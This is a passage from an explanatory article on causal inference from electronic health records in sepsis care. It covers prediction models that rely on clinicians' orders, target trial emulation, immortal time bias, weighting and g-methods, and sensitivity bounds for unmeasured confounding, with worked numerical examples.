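The software with no direct information about the patient's body did nearly as well, even though it sometimes had much less data. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had only half an hour of first-day charges, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that many risk models may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model meant to guide decisions about individuals should beat these scores. Otherwise, they write, it could confuse a doctor. If a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and rules it out after a normal test result, the model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered.

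The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that full-record models rely on doctors' orders. The two sets of scores come from different patients and hospitals. Very sick people also have both alarming test results and a long list of orders, so a model could identify them from either.

A more direct check is to look only at predictions made before doctors act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system from the records company Epic, in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.87 when every prediction up to discharge was counted, but 0.62 when only those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis were counted. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, after also excluding predictions made after doctors first ordered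 antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Some of the drop could be because earlier predictions have less data to draw on.

Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, told the press that the model's data probably encode "clinician suspicion" of sepsis. Epic responded that other organisations, which work differently, had published evidence that the model helped patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

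Epic had by then released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own data. The first had used antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, to predict sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. So better design can remove much of the problem, at least for prediction.

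Other results are more mixed. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at hospitals in Massachusetts without showing doctors its scores. Under the definition of sepsis most common in research, its AUC was 0.89. Excluding predictions made after doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. The AUC also depends on how predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as studies usually do, and 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis also includes only patients whom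 doctors eventually cultured and treated, a case of selective labels, so their study does not measure how well the model detects infections that everyone missed.

### Why more patients do not help

Averaging over more people, even across 42.9 million admissions, does not shrink an error that always points in the same direction. Doctors' individual quirks would cancel out if they were random, because some would push the estimate up and others would push it down. But doctors give more treatment to sicker people nearly everywhere, and Agniel and colleagues note that doctors and patients influence the data in "purposefully biased ways".

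For an average taken over $n$ patients, the expected squared error of an estimate is

$$E\big[(\text{estimate} - \text{truth})^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much outcomes vary between patients, and the bias is the gap between the truth and the figure that the estimate settles on as the data grow. Adding patients reduces only the last term. For the policy "never treat" in the earlier worked example, the estimated death rate was 18% and the true one 30%, a bias of 12 percentage points. The table gives the 95% confidence interval that an analyst would report for hospitals of different sizes, assuming the observed rate is 18% at each.

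| Patients in the records | Untreated patients | Estimated death rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 18% | 4% to 32% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 18% | 14.6% to 21.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 18% | 17.9% to 18.1% |

Only the smallest hospital's interval includes the true figure of 30%. The analyst with a million patients has the narrowest interval and the most reason to feel confident, but their estimate is just as wrong.

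Bias can also come from how researchers select patients from a large database. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, a 2025 guide for researchers, gives the example of comparing albumin, an expensive fluid, with ordinary salt solutions in patients whose bills include a code for sepsis. Hospitals are more likely to add the code when the treatment is costly. The albumin group will therefore include milder cases, while the salt-solution group will include only the most severe ones, making albumin look better than it is. Adding data from more hospitals that bill the same way would not remove this bias.

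A larger database may help by including a few of the untreated severe cases that Gottesman and colleagues lacked. More information about each patient can also help, if it includes the doctors' reasons for their decisions. In the worked example, adding a single column for severity would have helped more than adding 999,000 patients.

### Predicting risk under current care

Some of these criticisms have a good answer. A prognosis always assumes a certain standard of care, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out, so a model that predicts what will happen under current care is not wrong. In the invented example, a hospital estimating how many of next week's pneumonia patients will die should use the 6% figure for asthmatics, because its doctors will keep sending them to intensive care. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models to plan staffing and beds, and to give patients an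 idea of their outlook.

For these purposes, doctors' habits are useful information. The timing of a test reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which, according to Agniel and colleagues, are usually not coded anywhere else.

The reply holds only if nobody treats the prediction as advice, which is difficult to guarantee. The pneumonia models estimated the probability of death, not the effects of treatment. The plan to send low-risk patients home made them dangerous. Even using predictions for planning can change care. If a hospital assigned fewer intensive care nurses because its asthmatic patients had a low predicted risk, it might remove the care that kept their risk low.

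A sepsis alarm is meant to change what doctors do. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that doctors who see an unexpectedly high score may order extra tests to find out why, which would give the model data unlike the data it learned from. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts in their study may have influenced orders for cultures and antibiotics. This could have made the model look more accurate, although the rate of recorded sepsis stayed about the same as before.

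To decide whom to admit, a hospital needs a different number, the risk a patient would face if sent home, $P(Y^{\text{home}}=1 \mid L=l)$. This is a question about the effect of treatment, so answering it from records requires consistency, overlap and no unrecorded confounding. Overlap was poor for asthmatics in the pneumonia data because doctors treated nearly all of them aggressively. The same kind of records might give a usable answer for groups of patients whom doctors sometimes admitted and sometimes sent home.

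## The case for analysing records as an imitation of a trial

Epidemiologists who think records can answer questions about treatment start with the randomised trial that would settle the question, which they call the target trial. In *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*, Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) recommend writing the trial's protocol first, then using the records to imitate the trial when no real one is available.

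A target trial compares a few courses of treatment in patients whom a doctor could have enrolled at a specific moment. This is narrower than the AI Clinician's search for the best action in every state. One of the courses can be "follow the software's advice", so the method can in principle test a learned policy as well as a drug.

### Writing the protocol

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that the protocol must cover. The table shows each part for an invented trial of when to add vasopressin in septic shock.

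| Part | Target trial | Imitation from records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults whose norepinephrine dose has just reached 0.2 µg/kg/min and who have not had vasopressin | The same, using only facts recorded by that moment |
| Treatment strategies | Start vasopressin within an hour, or hold it back unless norepinephrine reaches 0.5 | The same |
| Assignment | By lottery | By the doctors, with adjustment for recorded differences |
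| Start of follow-up | The moment of the lottery | The moment the dose reaches 0.2 |
| Outcome | Death within 28 days | The same, from hospital and state death records |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as assigned, or estimate the effect of keeping to the strategy | Usually the effect of starting treatment or of keeping to the strategy |

*Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, which compared a Swedish heart registry with a randomised trial, describes treatment assignment as "the only unavoidable difference" between the trial and its imitation if everything else goes well. Writing the protocol can also show that the records cannot answer a question. For example, an analyst who wrote a protocol to study sending asthmatics with pneumonia home would find too few patients who had been sent home.

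### Immortal time

In a trial, patients qualify, are assigned a treatment and enter follow-up at almost the same time. An analyst working from records has to choose a date for each. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias because these dates did not match.

A hypothetical drug that does nothing shows how much damage this can do. Suppose 1,000 patients go into septic shock and 100 of them die on the first day. On the second day, doctors toss a coin for each of the 900 survivors and give the drug to 450. Afterwards, 90 patients in each group die, which is 20%.

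An analyst now starts follow-up at the onset of shock and groups patients by whether they ever received the drug. The treated group has 90 deaths among 450 patients, or 20%. The untreated group has those 90 deaths plus the 100 from the first day, so 190 among 550, or 35%. The useless drug appears to prevent about four deaths in ten because patients had to survive the first day to join the treated group. Epidemiologists call that day *immortal time*. Confounding cannot be the cause, because the doctors chose whom to treat by tossing a coin.

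The simplest fix is to start follow-up on the second day, when the coin is tossed, which gives 20% mortality in both groups. To cover patients from the onset of shock, an analyst can instead copy every patient, put one copy in each group, and drop a copy once the patient's care no longer matches that group. Both groups then include the 100 early deaths. After the coin toss, half the survivors' copies drop out of each group, so each remaining copy counts double, and each group has 100 + 2 × 90 = 280 deaths per 1,000 patients. Hansford and colleagues call this the clone-censor-weight approach. If doctors made the decision instead of a coin, the weights would have to vary with the patient's condition.

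Published errors have been as large as the invented one. Hansford and colleagues describe a re-analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Its results are hazard ratios, which compare how fast deaths or other events occur in two groups, and a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. With immortal time in the analysis, the ratio was 0.56, so the benefit seemed very large. When the researchers imitated the design of a randomised trial, it was 1.12, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.28, in line with the trial itself. In colon cancer, earlier studies had grouped patients by how many months of chemotherapy they completed. Someone who dies in the third month cannot complete six, so early deaths were counted in the short-course group, and the short course seemed to more than triple the death rate (hazard ratio 3.33). Correct timing brought the ratio down to 0.96, the same as in the randomised trial,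 though with a much wider interval.

Tests of treatment policies can have a related problem. If a patient leaves hospital or dies after two treatment decisions, the clinicians' choices had only two chances to differ from the software's advice. If an analyst compares patients whose whole stay matched the advice with everyone else, the matching group will contain too many short stays, and the result will depend partly on how those stays ended.

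### Weighting the 1,000 patients

Correct timing does not solve the problem that doctors choose whom to treat. In the 1,000-patient worked example, averaging over the severity groups gave the true death rates, 22.5% if doctors treat everyone and 30% if they treat nobody. *Inverse-probability weighting*, the method behind the weights in OVISS, gives the same rates. It weights each patient by one divided by their chance of getting the care they got.

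| Group | Patients | Chance of this care | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 | 25 |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 | 200 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 | 250 |

The treated patients now stand for 1,000 people, half of them severely ill, of whom 225 die, or 22.5%. The untreated stand for the same mixture, of whom 300 die, or 30%. In symbols, with $Y_i=1$ if patient $i$ died,

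$$P(\text{death if everyone gets } a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=a\}}{P(A=a \mid L=L_i)}\,Y_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{A_i=a\}$ is 1 for patients who got treatment $a$ and 0 for the rest. The formula also shows why overlap matters. If doctors withhold a treatment from only one severe patient in 100, that patient counts as 100 people, and a single death can swing the estimate. If they never withhold it, there is nobody to weight.

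With four groups, an analyst can read the chances and death rates off the table. With 48 measurements per patient, the analyst has to estimate them with a statistical model, which may be wrong. Averaging within groups relies on a model of who dies, and weighting relies on a model of whom doctors treat. *Doubly robust* estimation uses both and comes out right, given enough data, if either is right:

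$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(L_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=a\}}{e(L_i)}\big(Y_i - m(L_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the predicted risk of death under treatment $a$, and $e$ is the estimated chance of receiving it. The analyst starts from the predictions and corrects them using the weighted errors among patients who received the treatment.

Suppose the model of deaths is wrong and predicts 33% for every treated patient. Among the 100 mild treated patients, it predicts 33 deaths but 5 occurred, an error of −28, which becomes −140 after weighting by 5. Among the 400 severe ones, it predicts 132 but 160 occurred, an error of 28, which becomes 35 after weighting by 1.25. The errors total −105 per 1,000 patients, which lowers the estimate by 10.5 points, from 33% to 22.5%. If instead the model of deaths is right and the weights are wrong, the errors within each group cancel out and the estimate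 is still 22.5%. This protects against a badly fitted model but not against a column missing from the records, because both models would lack it.

### When one treatment changes the reason for the next

Sepsis care involves many decisions, and earlier ones affect the patient's condition when later ones are made. A vasopressor raises blood pressure, and four hours later the doctor uses the blood pressure to decide whether to continue the drug. The blood pressure is both a result of the first decision and a confounder for the second. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the usual example from outside intensive care, the HIV drug zidovudine. Doctors prescribe it according to a patient's count of CD4 immune cells, and earlier doses alter that count.

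Ordinary regression compares patients with the same recorded confounders, which can give the wrong answer when early treatment changes a confounder that affects later treatment. In an invented example, 2,000 patients are assigned by coin toss to receive early treatment or not. Four hours later, blood pressure is still low in 30% of those treated early and 60% of the others. Doctors then treat 80% of the patients with low pressure and 20% of the rest.

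| Early treatment | Pressure at four hours | Later treatment | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Yes | 240 | 96 (40%) |
| Yes | Low | No | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Yes | Adequate | Yes | 140 | 7 (5%) |
| Yes | Adequate | No | 560 | 56 (10%) |
| No | Low | Yes | 480 | 192 (40%) |
| No | Low | No | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| No | Adequate | Yes | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| No | Adequate | No | 320 | 32 (10%) |

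Without adjustment, patients treated both times died more often (103 of 380, or 27%) than patients treated neither time (92 of 440, or 21%), because doctors gave the later treatment mainly to sicker patients. Adjusting for blood pressure in a regression corrects this bias but hides the early treatment's benefit, which came entirely from raising the pressure. Among patients with the same pressure and the same later care, the death rate is identical with or without early treatment, so the regression would estimate no benefit.

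*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds a subtler reason for the failure. A patient whose pressure is low despite early treatment is probably sicker, in some way nobody recorded, than one whose pressure is low without that treatment. Comparing the two makes the treatment look harmful, even if the unrecorded sickness did not influence the doctors' decisions. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) point out in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* that this situation requires special methods even when the data include every confounder, accurately measured.

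One such method is the *g-formula*. Let $L_0$ be the facts recorded before the first decision, $A_0$ the first treatment, $L_1$ the facts recorded between the decisions and $A_1$ the second treatment. Then

$$E[Y^{a_0,a_1}] = \sum_{l_0}\sum_{l_1} E[Y \mid a_0,a_1,l_0,l_1]\;P(l_1 \mid a_0,l_0)\;P(l_0)$$

The analyst finds the death rate for each history under the chosen treatments, then averages these rates, weighting each by how common its history would be after the chosen first treatment. If everyone gets both treatments, 30% will have low pressure in between and 70% will not, so 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5% die. If nobody gets either, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% die. Giving both treatments cuts the death rate by more than half, although the raw comparison made it look harmful and the regression missed most of the benefit.

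Weighting gives the same answers. Each patient's weight is now one divided by the product of two chances:

$$E[Y^{a_0,a_1}] = E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_0=a_0,\,A_1=a_1\}\;Y}{P(A_0=a_0 \mid L_0)\;P(A_1=a_1 \mid L_0,A_0,L_1)}\right]$$

A patient with low pressure who was treated both times had a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of receiving that treatment, so counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. A patient with adequate pressure who was treated both times had a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance, so counts as 10. The 240 patients in the low-pressure group therefore count as 600 people, of whom 240 die, and the 140 in the adequate-pressure group count as 1,400, of whom 70 die. The total is 310 deaths among 2,000 people, or 15.5% again.

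With dozens of decisions, there are too many possible histories to add up. *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments*, a set of notes that follows Hernán and Robins's textbook, describes the usual solution. The analyst fits a model for each changing measurement, simulates a large population under the chosen treatments and averages the predicted outcomes. The weighting method also has problems with long series of decisions, because it multiplies together the probabilities of each decision, and a few patients end up with most of the weight.

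Reinforcement learning makes a similar calculation when it values a state by averaging over the states that may follow. Its users often assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against treating that assumption as proof that confounding has been removed. The epidemiologists' methods are no better at recovering missing information, but they require the analyst to state which facts $L_0$ and $L_1$ must contain.

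### Hormone therapy

The best-known success for this approach concerns hormones for women after menopause. Studies comparing users with non-users had suggested that the hormones protect the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 pooling of such studies, in which women on combined oestrogen and progestin had a relative risk of coronary heart disease of 0.66. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) then reported the opposite result from a randomised trial of 16,608 women, with a hazard ratio of 1.29 and a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63. The trial stopped early, chiefly because of breast cancer.

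Six years later Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the sources of the reassuring results. They treated it as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. This removes a bias that Hansford and colleagues blame for the original finding. Women who developed heart disease soon after starting hormones were less likely to be in the group of long-term users, so that group consisted largely of women who had already got through the dangerous early period without it.

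In the re-analysis, the hazard ratio for the first two years was 1.42, with an interval from 0.92 to 2.20. Hansford and colleagues describe this as an increased risk similar to the trial's, but the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, and the ratio over the whole follow-up was 0.96. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference from the trial to the length of follow-up and to how long ago the women had gone through menopause. The re-analysis removed a large false benefit, but the researchers knew the trial's result when they did it.

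### How often imitations agree with trials

A single famous case could be luck, so researchers have imitated many trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The team registered every protocol before comparing outcomes and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) pooled 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE.

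| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation with trial results | Difference within the range of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Others | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

An imitation counted as close if the records captured the comparison treatment and the outcome reasonably well and the trial had no feature that ordinary care lacks, such as making patients stop their existing medicine on entry. Wang and Schneeweiss drew up this definition after seeing the results, so their figure of 0.93 is somewhat too favourable. The 2026 review applied the same definition to many new pairs and still found a clear advantage for close imitations. Small studies pass the test in the last column easily, because their wide intervals make even large differences compatible with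 chance.

In RCT-DUPLICATE, adjustment brought the records close to the trial's result in some cases but not in others. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and related deaths was 0.87. The raw records gave 0.57, a much larger benefit, and adjustment brought the figure to 0.82. SAVOR-TIMI, another diabetes trial, found no effect (1.00), but the records gave 0.65 before adjustment and 0.81 after. Its imitation had to use patients on much cheaper drugs in place of a placebo group, and Wang and Schneeweiss had expected some confounding by income and social position, which insurance claims barely record. In IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, the treatment helped (0.85), while the adjusted records made it look harmful (1.13). Patients in that trial had to give up their usual medicines at the start, so the trial and its imitation may have measured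 different effects.

Ordinary studies of records do worse on some measures. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021) examined 29 reviews that compared such studies with trials. The average difference was small, but 43% of the pairs had an "extreme" difference. In the 2026 review, 17% of imitations differed widely from the trial's result, meaning that one ratio was less than 0.70 or more than 1.43 times the other. These figures cover different treatments, so better design may explain only part of the improvement.

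Almost all the imitations came after the trial's result was public, and only 17 of the 49 studies in the 2026 review had a publicly registered protocol. Researchers could have adjusted their choices until their results matched the trial's, or left failures unpublished. RCT-DUPLICATE guarded against this by predicting the results of two trials before they came out. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, it predicted 0.91 and the trial found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, in prostate cancer, it predicted 1.35 and the trial found 1.28, although that trial was too small to be a demanding test. Two good predictions are encouraging but far too few to settle the matter. Wang and colleagues also cite an older analysis of 16 comparisons in which the study of records came out before the trial. The studies of records markedly overestimated the benefit, though they were not designed to imitate trials.

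### Recorded confounders only

Even a perfect protocol corrects only errors of timing and selection, and the weighting corrects only for confounders recorded in the data. In the 1,000-patient example without the severity column, everyone's estimated chance would be 0.5 and everyone's weight 2, so weighting would leave the misleading raw death rates unchanged. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, a critique from October 2026, credits the framework with exposing persistent design flaws but questions whether the word "emulation" overstates what it can do.

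Past imitations may also make the method look more reliable than it is in intensive care, which supplied only two of the 106 pairs in the 2026 review. About two-thirds of the RCT-DUPLICATE trials compared one active drug with another. Hansford and colleagues note that confounding by indication tends to be a greater worry when a drug is compared with no treatment, because untreated patients are often less ill. Many sepsis decisions are of that kind, including whether to start vasopressin now or wait. Hospital records have an advantage over insurance claims, which omit drugs given during a hospital stay. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a re-analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE, found that starting treatment in hospital was one of three features that explained much of the disagreement between the imitations and the trials.

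OVISS used hospital data and weighting but still estimated a benefit that the later randomised trial of early vasopressin did not find. However, that trial did not test the OVISS rule itself.

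## How much can unrecorded reasons for treatment change the answer?

Even a careful imitation of a trial cannot adjust for what doctors knew and did not write down. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give examples from sepsis care. Doctors look at patients and talk to them, but little of what they learn enters the record in coded form. Many emergency patients have no earlier file at the hospital, so their long-term illnesses may be missing too. Undiagnosed heart failure may delay a patient's sepsis diagnosis, and therefore antibiotics, and may also make the patient more likely to die. Late antibiotics then look more harmful than they are. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, add two more unrecorded factors, social position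 and patients' attitudes to risk, which can determine whether patients get intensive or conservative treatment.

An unrecorded reason for treatment biases the comparison only if it is also related to the outcome. If a doctor gives more fluid out of habit, regardless of how sick the patients are, that habit does not bias the comparison and can even be useful.

### Two hospitals with identical records

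In the 1,000-patient worked example, 165 of the 500 treated patients died, compared with 90 of the 500 untreated patients. The treatment helped, but doctors gave it mostly to severe cases, and the database did not record severity.

At a second hypothetical hospital, all patients are equally ill, doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat, and the treatment raises the death rate from 18% to 33%. Its records would also show 165 deaths among 500 treated patients and 90 among 500 untreated. Any statistic calculated from the records would be the same at both hospitals, so an analyst could not use it to tell which one the data came from.

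This is why *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption that all confounders are recorded "unverifiable".

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024) turn the two-hospitals argument into a measurement. They train several models that all fit the same records but assume different hidden factors, then measure how much the models' estimates of a treatment's value differ. They call this variation "delphic" uncertainty. In simulated sepsis care, adding patients reduced the ordinary uncertainty that comes from having few of them, but it did not reduce delphic uncertainty, which grew when the hidden factor had more influence on the doctors.

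### A bound for one decision

An analyst who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can still ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Let $e$ be the recorded chance of treatment for patients with the same recorded facts, and $p$ the chance for a particular patient once the hidden factor is known. Suppose the hidden factor can raise or lower the odds of treatment by at most a factor $L$:

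$$\frac{1}{L} \;\le\; \frac{p/(1-p)}{e/(1-e)} \;\le\; L$$

If $L=1$, there is no hidden confounding. If $L=2$, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds of treatment. Kallus and Zhou use this model but write Γ instead of $L$.

When severity is hidden, every patient in the worked example has a recorded chance of treatment of 0.5, or odds of 1. The true odds therefore lie between $1/L$ and $L$, and the true chance $p$ lies between $1/(1+L)$ and $L/(1+L)$. Inverse-probability weighting counts each treated patient as $1/p$ people, so each weight lies between $1+1/L$ and $1+L$.

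Nobody knows which patients should have the large weights, so the analyst tries the extremes. The highest possible death rate comes from giving the largest weight to every treated patient who died and the smallest to every survivor. The lowest comes from doing the reverse. With $D$ deaths and $S$ survivors among the treated, and after dividing by the total weight (normalising), the limits are

$$\text{highest} = \frac{(1+L)D}{(1+L)D+(1+1/L)S} = \frac{LD}{LD+S}, \qquad \text{lowest} = \frac{D}{D+LS}$$

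The same formulas applied to the untreated patients give the limits for treating nobody.

| $L$ | Possible chance of treatment | Deaths if doctors treat all | Deaths if doctors treat none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | 29.1% to 37.1% | 15.5% to 20.8% |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 24.7% to 42.5% | 12.8% to 24.8% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 19.8% to 49.6% | 9.9% to 30.5% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 11.0% to 66.3% | 5.2% to 46.8% |

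At $L=1.2$, treating nobody looks better whatever effect the hidden factor has. At 1.5, the two ranges just begin to overlap, near 24.7%. So a hidden factor that moves the chance of treatment from 50% to 40% for some patients and 60% for others is enough to make the ranking uncertain.

The real hidden factor was much stronger. Doctors treated 80% of severe cases (odds of 4) and 20% of mild ones (odds of 1/4), so the true $L$ is 4. At that strength, the ranges run from about 11% to 66% and from 5% to 47%. They contain the true death rates, 22.5% and 30%, but also rates that would make the treatment very dangerous, so these records cannot show which of the two policies is better.

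These ranges are somewhat wider than necessary because the weights of the 500 treated patients should add up to exactly 1,000 people, and the extreme weights do not. Adding this requirement, as Kallus and Zhou do in a more general form, narrows the ranges at $L=4$ to 21–58% and 11–45%. The ranges then begin to overlap at $L=1.83$ instead of $L=1.5$, but the conclusion at the true strength is the same.

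### How strong a hidden factor might be

A sensitivity bound is only useful if someone can say which values of $L$ are realistic. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking doctors who make the decisions. Another approach is to treat a recorded variable as if it were missing and measure how much it influenced treatment. Pace and colleagues did this for doses of fluid and vasopressors in more than 33,000 intensive care stays from HiRID, a public database. They compared pairs of patients who were in the same recorded state but differed in the hidden variable, and measured the largest ratio between their chances of getting the same treatment.

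| Variable left out | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| Age | 48.2 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 |
| Trauma | 16.3 |
| Weight | 8.3 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 |
| Sepsis | 2.8 |
| Intoxication | 1.2 |

Severity in the worked example would score 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Ten of the 14 variables that Pace and colleagues tested scored higher, which makes $L=4$ seem less far-fetched. But each score is a maximum, which can come from a small group of unusual patients, and the typical influence of each variable was presumably much weaker. Real databases also include age and weight. Once an analyst has adjusted for these and dozens of other measurements, whatever is still missing may have less influence.

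### E-values

Medical papers more often report an E-value, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst first replaces it with $1/RR$. OVISS, the vasopressin study, reported an odds ratio of 0.81. When deaths are common, the square root of an odds ratio roughly approximates the risk ratio, here 0.90. Inverting it gives 1.11, and the formula then gives 1.46, the E-value that Kalimouttou and colleagues reported. The same steps applied to the upper end of their confidence interval, 0.91, give 1.27. A confounder of that strength could be enough to make the interval include 1, which means no effect.

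The worked example shows that a larger E-value can mislead. Treated patients died 33/18 = 1.83 times as often as untreated ones, even though the treatment did no harm. The E-value is 3.07, so a reader might doubt that doctors had overlooked anything strong enough to explain the difference, since it would have to triple both the chance of treatment and the risk of death. Yet severe disease was four times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and it raised the risk of death at least fivefold.

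An E-value is the estimated effect on another scale, so it contains no information about whether a strong confounder exists. Judging that takes medical knowledge of what the database lacks. Several weaker confounders together can also bias the estimate as much as one strong confounder. The E-value addresses only confounding, not other biases. It would be high for the useless drug in the immortal-time example, where there was no confounding, and a high E-value was falsely reassuring in a stroke study discussed later.

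### Why the ranges widen with every decision

An AI that manages sepsis makes many decisions for each patient, and small biases in each can accumulate. Namkoong and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately extreme case. Suppose half of all patients will survive whatever doctors do, and doctors have a faint sense of which patients will survive. At each decision, they treat the future survivors 59% of the time and the others 41% of the time. Because the treatment has no effect, a policy of always treating would give 50% survival.

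To evaluate that policy by importance sampling, an analyst looks at the patients whom doctors treated at every decision. Patients who will survive are slightly more likely to stay in this group at each decision, so they gradually come to make up most of it.

| Decisions | Estimated survival if doctors always treat | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 50% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 50% |

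Eighteen decisions cover three days of care when the records are divided into four-hour bins. The hidden factor in this case is weak, with an $L$ of only 1.41 at each decision, but it makes a useless treatment look almost perfectly effective.

Sensitivity bounds widen for the same reason. Importance sampling multiplies one weight per decision, so the possible errors multiply as well. If the recorded chance of treatment is 50% each time and $L$ is 1.5, each weight is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. After 18 decisions, a patient's total weight is uncertain by a factor of $1.5^{18}$, or nearly 1,500. Even at $L=1.1$, the factor is more than five. Kallus and Zhou warn that bounds that allow for the worst case at every step may be too cautious to be useful.

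Both teams get narrower bounds by assuming more about the hidden factor. Kallus and Zhou assume that earlier treatment does not influence it. This assumption is reasonable for a patient's income, but not for mottled skin, which changes as fluids and vasopressors take effect. They tested their method on small artificial problems, such as a three-by-three grid with a hidden wind, not on medical data.

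Namkoong and colleagues assume that the hidden factor affects only one decision. In their example, it affects the first decision about antibiotics when a patient arrives with sepsis, and clinicians then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation with up to five decisions per patient, they compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them. Giving them was better, but the hidden factor made the advantage look larger than it was.

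They measure its strength by Γ, the largest ratio between the odds of treatment for two patients with different values of the hidden factor. $L$ instead compares a patient with the recorded average. Severity in the worked example has an $L$ of 4 but a Γ of 16. They generated the data with Γ = 5, so that simulated doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of some patients and 31% of others. Their bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each patient's weight by Γ, showed this only up to 1.75.

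So a conclusion can survive fairly strong hidden confounding if the confounding affects only one decision. It is hard to believe that only one vasopressor decision is confounded, because doctors repeatedly examine the patient to recognise unstable shock, as the sepsis guidelines recommend. Namkoong and colleagues also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten decisions, because too few patients had received care that matched the policy.

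In another simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, standard evaluation made the worse of two programmes look better. The bounds at Γ = 2 showed that a hidden factor could account for all of that programme's apparent advantage.

### A simulated test with variables hidden

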